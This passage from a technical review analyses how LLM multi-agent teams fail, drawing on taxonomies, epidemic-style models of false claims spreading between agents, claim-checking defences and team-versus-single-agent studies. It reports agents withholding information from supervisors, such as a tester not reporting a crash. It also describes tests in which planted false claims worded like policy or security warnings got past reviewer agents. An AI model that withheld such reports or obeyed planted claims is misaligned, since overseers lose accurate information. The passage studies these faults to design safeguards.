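| Command | Mismatch between reasoning and action | 13% | The programmer decides to repair one function but edits another |
| Feedback | Failing to ask for clarification | 7% | The programmer guesses what an unclear request means |
| Feedback | Withholding information | 1% | The tester sees a crash but does not report it |
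| Feedback | Ignoring another agent's input | 2% | The programmer receives a review and changes nothing |
| Process model | Losing conversation history | 3% | The programmer returns to a design that the team has rejected |
| Process model | Resetting the conversation | 2% | The team reopens requirements that it had settled |
| Process model | Derailing from the task | 7% | A discussion of the game's rules turns into one about its artwork |
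| Stopping | Repeating steps | 16% | The team carries out a finished phase again |
| Stopping | Not knowing when to stop | 12% | The reviewer keeps requesting changes to a finished program |
| Stopping | Ending too early | 6% | The product officer closes a discussion with constraints still open |
| Checking | No or incomplete verification | 8% | The reviewer checks only that the code compiles |
| Checking | Incorrect verification | 9% | The reviewer sees an illegal move and takes it for a legal one |

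When the labels are sorted this way, about a third concern stopping, more than any other part of the control structure. This is hard to see in the original grouping, which puts repetition and unawareness of stopping conditions under system design but premature endings under verification. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) instead links the three original groups to places where checks can be added: task and role specifications, handoffs, and completion criteria.

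Some failure modes fit the control structure badly. A mismatch between reasoning and action occurs inside an agent, which the diagram shows as a single box. Disobeying the task specification can have many causes, as the chess game showed, so its place under "command" is only a starting point. Repeated steps could also belong under "process model" if the agent repeats them because it has lost track of what it has done.

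Two labels can also describe the same missing feedback. In one run outside the software companies, a supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it used the email address anyway and did not tell the supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask for the correct login details, and after several attempts it marked the task as failed. One agent withheld information and the other failed to ask for it, but in the control structure both faults lie on the path that should carry the login tool's requirements to the supervisor. Sending the documentation to the supervisor would repair that path.

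Cemri and colleagues' list of failure modes has no entry for several STPA hazards. They define a failure as a run that does not achieve its intended task, so a team that finishes its program but deletes a customer's data could count as successful. The list also has no mode for a wrong specification that every agent follows, a receiver that mistakes a report for an order, or two agents that write to the same file at once. In ChatDev's original design, work moves forward from phase to phase, so two programmers have little opportunity to overwrite each other's work.

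*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that keep their information private and found further gaps in Cemri and colleagues' list of failure modes. For example, no mode covers a team that never discovers that one of its members has a capability it needs. The list also includes lost history, conversation resets and repeated steps, which can only occur in a shared process, and the study found no counterpart to them among its agents. Cemri and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete.

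### Whether past failures predict those of a new design

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also object that a developer who has a design and the list of 14 failure modes still cannot tell which ones that design is most likely to have. The overall shares of failures offer limited help because they combine different workflows. Cemri and colleagues found that verification problems were the least common of the three groups in ChatDev, while misalignment between agents was the least common in AG2, another framework.

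Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to predict the weaknesses of five arrangements before testing them. They then had each one estimate the probability of "yes" for the same 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. All five used Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and prompt template, and none had web search.

The Brier score measures the error of such estimates. It is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". It has three parts:

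Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error is low if, for example, events with an estimated probability of 80% occur about 80% of the time. Resolution is high if the estimates separate likely events from unlikely ones. A good forecaster has low calibration error and high resolution.

| Arrangement | Predicted calibration error | Observed | Predicted resolution | Observed |
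|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents, averaged | Moderate | 0.020 | High | 0.110 |
| Agents that criticise each other | Improves over rounds | 0.020 | Declines over rounds | 0.100 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | Low | 0.025 | Moderate | 0.112 |
| Fixed pipeline | Depends on the first stage | 0.013 | Depends on the first stage | 0.109 |
| Agents that must reach consensus | Very low | 0.026 | Very low | 0.094 |

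Nechepurenko and Shuvalov count three of their five predictions as upheld: those for the independent agents, the critics (in part) and the consensus group. This count is generous, because they had predicted a very low calibration error for the consensus group and it had the highest. They had also added the words "relative to the convergence point", which makes the prediction hard to refute.

The differences in Brier score were also too small for firm conclusions. The lowest p-value among the ten pairwise comparisons was 0.075, above the corrected threshold of 0.005. The researchers estimated that it would take about 500 questions to distinguish even the consensus group from the rest. No arrangement beat the market price.

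The 14 modes do not include calibration error or resolution, so the test does not directly address the objection. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov matched modes to a few striking examples only after the experiment. In one example, four arrangements had no useful information about a football bet and gave a probability of 50%, while the pipeline gave 25%, which was further from the outcome. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute the pipeline's worse forecast to later stages that built on an earlier analysis without checking whether it contained any evidence.

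Hazard analysis partly answers the objection. An analyst can tell from the control structure, before any run, that a reviewer whose only feedback comes from a compiler cannot reliably catch illegal chess moves. But the analyst cannot tell how often the programmer will get the rules wrong. Developers need to test their own workflow to find that out, and the list can help them choose which faults to count.

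### Large coding teams on one repository

In 2026, developers reported on much larger teams, with newer models and many agents editing the same code repository at once. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the company behind Cursor ran hundreds of agents on single projects for weeks. The company's first design gave all agents equal status. They coordinated through a shared file, where each agent claimed a task and recorded its progress. A lock was supposed to let only one agent change the file at a time.

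Agents held the lock on a shared file too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them worked only as fast as two or three. If each agent needs the lock for a fraction *f* of the time a task takes, the team can work no faster than 1/*f* agents that never wait for it. A limit of two or three agents corresponds to holding the lock for between a third and a half of each task. Some agents also failed while holding the lock, and others changed the file without taking it. Taking a lock is a command with a duration, so an analyst using STPA would have to ask what happens if an agent holds the lock too long, and whether anything stops an agent that ignores it.

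Cursor's developers then let agents read freely but had the system reject a write if the data had changed since the agent last read it. This removed the waiting and was more robust. But the agents now made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard problems. In STPA-Teaming, this would be a gap, because every agent had the authority to take on a hard task but the design did not require any of them to do so.

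In the third design, which helped most, planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed them without coordinating with each other, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems, although some agents still ran far too long. Hundreds of workers could add code to the same branch with few conflicts, and one team of agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. The developers also tried an integrator role to handle quality control and conflicts, but dropped it because it created more bottlenecks than it removed.

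Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents at Anthropic that wrote a C compiler without an orchestrator. They ran on Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks, cost just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small file to the repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program Git forced the second to choose another. Unlike Cursor's single lock, each claim covered only one task, which may explain why Carlini does not report similar delays.

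These claims worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could choose a different test. They stopped helping when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling it was one huge task, and sixteen agents accomplished no more than one, because each ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in that selection, and further tests could narrow it down. This let the agents work in parallel again, finding different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files still failed together even though each worked separately, and finding those pairs required another kind of test.

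Cursor's developers changed who assigned the tasks, and Carlini changed what the agents could see. Both accounts come from the developers and lack controlled comparisons. Lin says that much of the system's behaviour depended on the wording of the prompts, so the structure may not account for all of the improvement.

Peer agents also duplicated code and broke each other's work. Carlini assigned one agent to merge code that duplicated existing functions. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests and stricter rules to prevent this. This check runs outside the agents, unlike the ChatDev reviewer's verdict. Carlini warns that the tests have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

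The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites and could build a working Linux system. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and compared it to a competent textbook implementation. But the agents never got the compiler to produce code compact enough for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, the type in most PCs, so it calls GCC for that stage. Carlini discloses this, but a test that checked only whether Linux starts would pass whether or not the compiler called GCC. Running the same test on a machine without GCC would reveal the missing part.

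## One false statement passed from agent to agent

When Carlini's agents broke each other's code, external tests showed that something was wrong. Most statements that agents pass on have no such test. If one agent writes that a pump has no open recall, the next agent often has only that sentence to rely on. How far a mistake spreads depends on how often agents repeat what they read, how often something corrects them, and which agents read which others' output.

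### Ten handoffs in a row

The simplest model of a pipeline multiplies the chances of success at each handoff, as with the caveat that had to survive four summaries. If each of ten handoffs preserves a true statement 98% of the time, the statement survives all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Engineers use the same product for machines that stop when any one part fails. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the formula for language models, with *N* steps that each fail with probability ε:

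P(correct result) = (1 − ε)^*N*

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the result is correct only if every step is. If errors cluster in a few difficult runs, the other runs do better than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, the same 2% of runs would fail at every handoff, and 98% of statements would still be correct at the end.

Measured success rates fall both below and above the formula's predictions. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of increasing length. One of them, Qwen3 30B, solved 75.8% of the short tasks, so the formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, for tasks about four times as long. The model solved 22% of those. The average over all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is above the 34% that the formula predicts.

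The second assumption fails when later agents can correct a mistake. Suppose each handoff still turns 2% of true statements false, but also turns 10% of false ones true again. After ten handoffs 88% of statements are true, and the share never drops below 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02), or 83%, however long the chain. Without correction, only 13% would be true after a hundred handoffs.

Real agents do correct each other. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents, where each agent saw the question and all earlier answers. Of the claims they tracked from one answer to the next, agents corrected 35%, made 7% worse and left 21% false. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the last.

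Part of that drop comes from the choice of models. The averages in the study imply that GPT-5.3 always came first in these chains and Llama 3 70B always third. When Jamshidi and colleagues put GPT-5.3 last, it scored about 0.33, still better than its 0.42 in first place, so reading earlier answers seems to help. But the process also loses some true detail. Agents deleted or wrongly "corrected" 15% of claims, and factual accuracy fell from 79% to 77%.

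Correction was rarer in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025), which used older models. A planner, an executor and a critic answered multiple-choice questions in turn. Depending on the model, the critic corrected a wrong answer in 3 to 5% of cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in up to 2%. Most of the remaining errors started with the planner.

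The product also covers only one statement passed along a single chain of agents. In many workflows, an agent sends its message to several others, and each may repeat it. An 18% chance that a statement arrives wrong therefore doesn't measure how many agents will then rely on it.

### A model borrowed from epidemics

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use equations from epidemiology to describe repetition and correction together. They follow a single false claim through a team of agents, for example that a program needs a certain version of a software library. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion depends on the claim. A programmer agent can therefore adopt a wrong version number by building on it without repeating it. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it.

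Let *sᵢ*(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim in round *t*. The next round follows from this equation:

*sᵢ*(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) · *sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · *sⱼ*(*t*))]

The recovery rate δ is the chance per round that an agent drops the claim because it forgets, reconsiders or is corrected by an outside check. The first term is therefore the probability that the agent had the claim and kept it. The spread rate β is the chance per round that one colleague who has adopted the claim gets a given reader to adopt it. The product, taken over all colleagues *j* whose messages agent *i* reads, is the chance that none of them succeeds. With β = 0.37, an agent that reads one such colleague has a 37% chance of adopting the claim, and an agent that reads four has a chance of 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%. The equation treats these as four independent attempts, even if all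 four colleagues copied the same message.

While few agents have adopted the claim, the equation is nearly linear. Each round then multiplies the expected number of adopters by about

1 − δ + β · ρ

so the claim spreads at first if βρ is greater than δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the message graph, the diagram of who reads whom. Imagine that every agent forwards every message it receives to all its readers. In the long run the number of copies grows by some average factor per round, and that factor is the spectral radius. Mathematically, it is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the table that records the links.

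If five agents all read each other, each copy becomes four in the next round, so the spectral radius is 4. With a coordinator and four workers, a copy at the coordinator becomes four copies, and each worker sends one back. The copies quadruple every two rounds, so the radius is √4 = 2. The radius cannot exceed the largest number of links at any one point, which is why highly connected hubs help an epidemic spread (*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*, 2025).

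### Five agents that all read each other

Xie and colleagues estimated the two rates by running teams of five agents for five rounds, 20 times for each arrangement. For the fully connected team, they obtained β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. The growth factor is therefore 1 − 0.025 + 0.37 × 4, or about 2.46 per round. The table compares this factor with the full equation, starting from one agent that has adopted the claim.

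| Round | Adopters at 2.46 times per round | Adopters by the full equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 36.3 | 4.8 |

By the second round, the growth factor gives more adopters than there are agents, so the early phase that the criterion describes lasts only about one round in a team this small.

The fitted rates also need careful interpretation. Xie and colleagues obtained them by planting a random codeword, rather than a false claim, and counting the agents that reproduced it exactly. This measures spread without any dispute about what is true. But an agent has no reason to doubt a codeword, so a recovery rate near zero is not evidence that agents fail to correct falsehoods. Each fit also estimated two rates from only four data points. When they fitted the same equation to logs from tests with false claims, the typical error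 was about 17 percentage points, compared with 4 for the codeword in the fully connected team.

### The one-way chain

One arrangement is a pipeline, which Xie and colleagues call layered. Their appendix defines it as five agents in a row, each reading only the one before it. If every agent forwards everything, a message from the first agent reaches the fifth after four rounds and goes no further, because no agent reads the fifth. The number of copies drops to zero, so the spectral radius is 0. Since β × 0 can never exceed δ, the criterion predicts no growth, but the codeword ended up in 92% of the agents.

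The full equation works well for this case. With the fitted rates β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005 and a claim that starts at the first agent, it gives 1.9 expected adopters after one round, 2.8 after two, 3.7 after three and 4.7 after four, which is 93% of the team.

The criterion fails because it concerns the long run. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) defines the threshold as the point below which an epidemic dies out over time and above which it persists. The claim does eventually die out in the chain, because the first agent has a 0.5% chance of dropping it each round and no other agent can pass it back. At that rate, the probability that the first agent still holds the claim takes about 138 rounds to halve, but the pipeline delivers its result after five.

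In epidemiology, Li, Wang and Van Mieghem (2013) found in *Epidemic threshold in directed networks* that one-way links lower the spectral radius. Sanchez (2026) shows in *What $R_0$ Deletes* that cases can still increase at first when the radius is low. In one constructed example with a radius of 0.6, one case leads to 2.6 cases in the next generation, then 2.16, then 1.48. Sanchez found only small bursts in contact data from 177 countries, but that finding does not apply to pipelines, because human contact is mostly mutual and a pipeline runs in one direction.

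Any workflow without a loop has a spectral radius of zero, however many agents read each result. That includes the life-insurance pipeline described at the start and any other fixed sequence of steps. Xie and colleagues also tested a chain with a few random backward links, which can only raise the radius, and measured a lower coverage of 82%. An analyst should therefore use the criterion only for the parts of a workflow where messages can loop. For the rest, multiplying the probabilities along the path works better, as in the serial calculation. In the chain, a false claim reaches the fifth agent from the first on the first pass with probability 0.92⁴, or 72%.

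### An outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then tested how a plausible error spreads in six common frameworks. They gave one agent instructions containing an outdated notice about a change of data source and counted how many of the three or four agents in each team adopted it. In five frameworks, all agents had adopted it by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents had adopted it. Several teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but these agents did not stop the notice from spreading.

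These figures overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread. The notice was in the agent's own instructions, which it is supposed to follow, and a reviewer who could not look up the current data source had no way to know the notice was out of date. In a second series of tests, Xie and colleagues put a false claim into an ordinary message instead. A bare claim seldom reached the final result, although in one setting with MetaGPT it did in 47% of runs. When the claim was worded like company policy or a security warning, it got through in more than three quarters of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where it got through in 32 to 52%. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who is speaking by how a passage sounds.

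Xie and colleagues derive three weaknesses from these experiments. The first, which they call cascade amplification, is that agents become more likely to adopt a claim when they receive it from several other agents. In pipelines, the notice spread one agent at a time. In teams with a coordinator, it spread to nearly every agent as soon as the coordinator adopted it. In groups with a shared conversation, it reached every agent within three steps.

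Topological fragility means that how far an error spreads depends on where it starts. In LangGraph, an error planted at the coordinator infected 100% of the team, while one planted at a worker infected 9.7%. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. The linear model predicts the direction of this difference but underestimates its size. For a coordinator with three workers, it predicts that an error at the coordinator will have √3 (about 1.7) times the effect of one at a worker, but the measured ratios were about 10 and 6. Both worker figures are below 25%, the share that one infected agent makes up in a team of four. In many runs, then, the worker with the planted error probably did not adopt it, possibly because the coordinator never called on that worker.

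The third weakness, consensus inertia, is the idea that a false claim becomes harder to remove once later work builds on it. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Xie and colleagues corrected the error at step 2, 4 or 6 and counted 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 polluted rounds, respectively, before the correction. That count would rise with a later correction even if every correction were equally easy.

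### Checking each claim on its way

Xie and colleagues' remedy is a program that intercepts every message between agents, splits it into individual claims, and compares each with a record of claims it has confirmed. A claim that follows from the record passes. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns the message to its sender with the evidence for revision, up to a fixed number of times. The treatment of claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts depends on the mode. In "Speed" mode, the program forwards them labelled as uncertain. In "Balanced" mode, it checks them against outside evidence if they come from an influential agent, such as one that summarises or decides. In "Strict" mode, it checks them all.

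The next table compares these modes with self-reflection, in which each agent rereads its own message before sending it. The costs are averages over runs that produced a usable result without the false claim.

| Method | Final result free of the claim | Usable and free of the claim | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
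| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The program thus kept the claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs in every mode, averaged over frameworks and types of claim. The worst combination was LangGraph in Speed mode, at 58%. Strict mode used almost twice as many tokens as Balanced and raised the share by one or two percentage points. In a separate test of the program's components, unprotected runs used about 7,400 tokens, so protection multiplied token use by roughly three to eight.

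In the same component test, a program that could detect false claims but not block or return messages kept only 3% of results clean, hardly more than the 2% with no protection. In STPA terms, the detector supplied feedback, but no controller had a control action for responding to it. Blocking too much is also a fault. A guard that judged whole messages kept 79% of results free of the claim, but only 11% were both clean and usable.

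Xie and colleagues estimated the rates again with the program switched on. In LangGraph, Strict mode cut β from 0.42 to 0.04 and the final coverage from 80% to 4%. But βρ was still greater than δ, so by the criterion the false statement would still be expected to spread, with a growth factor of about 1.07 per round. Strict mode helped because growth that slow matters little in a short run, so it would not reliably protect a workflow that runs for hundreds of rounds.

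The record of confirmed claims creates another hazard. If the program confirms a false claim by mistake, it will pass every repetition of that claim and send back true statements that contradict it. The record is the program's process model, and the design needs a way to correct it.

### Where a claim came from

A less intrusive approach attaches a history to each message without changing the message itself. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a framework that stores each claim separately from its source, evidence, degree of support and route between agents. In five-stage pipelines, agents that received this information changed the meaning of claims less and added fewer unsupported details than agents that received only text. The framework neither verifies nor blocks claims, so a false claim with a well-documented history can still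 reach later agents.

A claim's history helps most when several agents seem to confirm each other. If the source is attached, code can count two reports from the same dealer's page as one confirmation. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents store unverified claims in shared memory and later retrieve them as premises. Correcting the agent that made the mistake is not enough if the false claim remains in a file that other agents will read. The history also records where the claim went, which shows which copies to remove.

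Such a record is hard to keep because agents rarely copy a sentence exactly. They paraphrase it, merge it with others or draw a conclusion from it. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), reliably tracking single claims through long runs is still an unsolved problem. Putting a few decisive claims in a separate field that code copies avoids the problem for those claims, as in the pump example.

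### Which feedback path supplies recovery

The model combines everything that removes a false claim into a single number, δ. A hazard analysis has to consider each correction separately, because δ does not show which arrow in the control structure removes the claim. Suppose the recall worker misspells pump D's name when searching the regulator's database. The search returns nothing, and the worker reports "D: no open recalls". The table lists five paths that might correct this error.

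| Path | Source of its information | Can it correct the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The recall worker rereads its report | The report and the empty search | Hardly, because the two agree |
| A reviewer compares the draft with the reports | The same report | No |
| A second worker repeats the search | The regulator's database | Yes, unless it copies the misspelt name |
| Program code looks up the pump's registration number | The regulator's database | Yes |
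| A technician finds the recall notice on delivery | The regulator | Yes, but after the purchase |

The first two paths can do little to correct the claim because their information comes from the claim itself. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that models do not reliably improve their answers by reviewing them without outside evidence, and sometimes make them worse. The 32% for self-reflection in Xie and colleagues' tests is consistent with this. Adding a reviewer to the diagram therefore does not by itself make recovery possible. The analyst should trace each feedback path to its origin and count it only if it starts from a source that the claim has not passed through and the correction arrives before the loss. The safety constraint is that no agent may recommend a pump until program code has matched the pump's registration number against the regulator's database.

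The spread model gives some guidance on where to put a check. If a coordinator has four workers and a check stops 90% of the false claims in the messages it covers, checking everything the coordinator sends out lowers the effective spectral radius from 2 to √0.4, or about 0.63. Checking only one worker's reports lowers it to √3.1, or about 1.76. Balanced mode relies on this difference, and its results were close to those of Strict mode.

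In a one-way chain, a claim from the first agent has a 72% chance of reaching the last agent on the first pass. The same check lowers that chance to 7%, wherever in the chain it is placed. A late check also catches mistakes that agents make along the way. Placing the check early protects the agents in between, which matters if they spend money, change files or write to a shared memory before the chain ends. The hospital needs a check just before the recommendation goes to the buyer, while a payment workflow needs one before each payment.

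Removing links between agents slows the spread of errors, but it also slows the spread of correct answers. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave teams of six GPT-3.5 agents 500 questions that they normally answered correctly and made one agent give a wrong answer. Teams connected in a chain were up to 19% less sensitive to the wrong answer than fully connected teams. The researchers also gave one agent the right answer to 500 questions that the teams normally got wrong, and fully connected teams were up to 10.5% more responsive to it. Teams with a moderate number of links were the most accurate.

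### Severity, differing agents and changing links

Coverage is a poor measure of harm. A wrong company slogan does little damage even if all four agents in a team adopt it, but the invoice company loses €8,200 if only its payer wrongly accepts that a debt is open. Reid and colleagues leave severity out of their risk analysis because it depends on how an organisation uses its agents. In STPA, severity comes from the list of losses. The analyst can start from each loss, identify which claims would lead to it and which agent would have to accept them, and then estimate the chance that a false version reaches that agent.

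The model also uses the same β for every pair of agents and the same δ for every agent. Yet the β fitted to logs of tests with false claims differed between CrewAI and LangGraph, though both have a coordinator with workers. It was 0.22 for one and 0.47 for the other, with final shares of 42% and nearly 100%. The order of models also mattered in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains. A developer can replace the single β with a table of measured rates for each pair and use the spectral radius of that table, but this takes far more test runs. The model also treats each colleague's influence as independent, so it doesn't account for an agent that gives way because most of its peers agree.

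Links can change from one round to the next, so looking at a single round can mislead an analyst. Suppose two agents take turns writing to each other. Each round has only a one-way link, so its spectral radius is zero. But with β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, the claim grows by about 18% per round at first, because it travels back and forth. *Epidemic Threshold of an SIS Model in Dynamic Switching Networks* (2015) therefore uses the joint spectral radius, which measures the fastest long-run growth that any sequence of link patterns can produce.

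A simpler and more cautious method is to draw every link the workflow could use and treat them all as permanent. For the two agents, this gives a growth of 35% per round. An orchestrator that creates workers as it runs has no fixed diagram, but if the code limits the number of workers, the diagram can show that maximum. With at most ten workers that communicate only with the orchestrator, the spectral radius cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2.

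## One agent, a coordinator or peers: controlled comparisons

The links between agents affect whether a team finishes its task, as well as how errors spread. A developer who adds a coordinator to catch mistakes may therefore end up with a team that fails more often than a single agent would. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most comprehensive controlled comparison to date. Its 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, an arrangement of agents and one of six benchmarks.

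### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with three agents besides any coordinator. In an independent team, the agents work without communicating, and a final step merges their results. In a coordinated team, a coordinator, called the orchestrator in the earlier cases, directs its workers and checks what they return. In a peer team, the agents debate over several rounds. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the workers exchange some messages directly. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and every arrangement had the same tools and task prompts.

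The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with three of the four kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Coordinator | Peers | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | −19% | −6% | +2% |
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | +81% | +75% | +57% |
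| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | −50% | −41% | −70% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 63% | −1% | +6% | −11% |

The results range from −70.0% for independent agents in PlanCraft to +80.8% for a coordinator in financial analysis. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. A financial question splits into parts that agents can research separately, such as news, company filings and effects on operations. In PlanCraft, every crafting step changes the inventory that the next step depends on, so agents that divide the work have to keep telling each other which items are left.

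The comparison only loosely achieved its aim of holding computing effort constant. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a coordinator could run three workers for five rounds of three steps each, or 45 steps in total. The two arrangements succeeded about equally often overall, but the single agent achieved 67.7 successes per unit of tokens and the coordinated team 21.5, which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens. This imbalance favours the teams, so their losses in PlanCraft are more convincing, but it is unclear how much of their gain in financial analysis came from the extra computation.

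### How well the results predict a new case

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's capability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. When they tested it on configurations left out of the fit, it explained about 37% of the variation in success rates (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler equation with only capability, tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, so the measures of coordination added little.

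The same equation picked the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a model based only on capability. The two results are compatible because choosing an arrangement requires only ranking the options. Anyone who knows that single agents usually do best in PlanCraft can choose correctly there without being able to predict the score.

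That advantage depends on having earlier results from the same benchmark, and even then it may not carry over to newer models. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on the web research benchmark. The equation predicted that the hybrid team would do best with all three, with a success rate of 56%. Hybrid teams succeeded on 39 to 44% of tasks, and either the team with a coordinator or the team of peers did best with each model.

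### The 45% rule

The study's best-known result is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The proposed explanation is that a capable agent leaves few mistakes for a team to correct, but coordination still adds overhead. The threshold is the point in the equation where the general benefit of more agents (a coefficient of 0.040) cancels the penalty for a high single-agent score (−0.236).

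The data determine this point poorly. The 95% interval for the benefit runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so there may be no benefit. The penalty is clearer, but its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105 once Kim and colleagues account for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. Only the coefficient for the single agent's score remains significant after this correction, and it shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easier for teams. In the table above, three benchmarks have single-agent scores between 32 and 35%, yet the coordinator's effect ranges from −19% to +81%.

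The rule predicted the direction of the effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks. But Kim and colleagues counted the best of four teams in each case, whereas a developer has to choose a team before seeing the results. On the command-line benchmark, six models scored below 45% on their own. Adding a coordinator raised two of those scores, lowered two and left two unchanged.

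Each of these cases also had only 20 tasks. Suppose a single agent and a team both have a true success rate of 45%. With 20 tasks, the single agent's measured score will typically be off by 11 points. The team will probably appear to help if that score is 34% and to do harm if it is 56%. Chance alone therefore produces some of the pattern the rule describes. In the published version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

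### A test with newer models and simulated customers

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They registered their plan in advance, used six models from three families and ran about 7,950 conversations with a customer played by another model. They compared a single agent with a team in which a coordinator talked to the customer, a database agent carried out the coordinator's orders, and an adviser answered the coordinator's questions about company policy.

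The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 usable combinations of model and company and about equally well in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points. The team lost 13 and 22 points in the two combinations where the single agent's success rate was clearly below 45%, which is where the rule predicts a gain. With Gemini 3 Flash at the telephone company, success fell from 91% to 11%.

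A token limit explains part of this. Yang and Shi let each team write up to four times the 75th-percentile token count for single-agent conversations, and between 15 and 68% of the team's conversations reached that limit. But in the Gemini 3 Flash example, even the conversations that finished within the limit succeeded only 33% of the time. When Yang and Shi removed the limit for three combinations with low single-agent scores, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

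The other part of the explanation is that the coordinator ordered changes to the database without ever having received the list of commands that the database agent could execute. Only 680 of its 2,744 orders (25%) went through exactly as written. Some named a tool that did not exist, others used the wrong labels for the data, and the database agent refused or diverted 41%. In STPA terms, the coordinator's process model lacked the control actions available to the agent below it, a fault that a control diagram would have revealed.

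Giving the coordinator the list raised the number of correctly executed orders to 13 of 18 in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this repair. The 28-point loss is therefore a result for this particular team, which lacked the list, and is weaker evidence about coordinators in general. The result also depends on which model plays the customer. Replacing that model produced the one combination without a loss, in which the team gained 10 points.

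Yang and Shi could not determine whether the team's disadvantage grows as models improve, because the differences between companies were too large. They review other comparisons from 2026 that limited or counted the computation used. In one by Tran and Kiela, a single agent was best or tied for best at every thinking budget except the smallest.

### What the figure of 17.2 measures

Kim and colleagues' most quoted safety result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a coordinator limits the amplification to 4.4 times. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent. In the same study, a single agent succeeded in 46.6% of runs and failed in 53.4%, so even a team that failed every time would fail only 1.87 times as often (1 / 0.534).

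The confusion is understandable, because one passage in the paper defines error amplification as exactly this ratio:

*A* = failure rate of the team / failure rate of the single agent

The revised paper calls this the task-level measure and gives a value of about 1.1 to 1.3. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are for a different, trace-level measure. A trace is the record of the agents' work, including all the intermediate steps, and Kim and colleagues estimate this measure by analysing the tokens in the traces. A trace can contain many errors, so the measure is not capped at 1.87.

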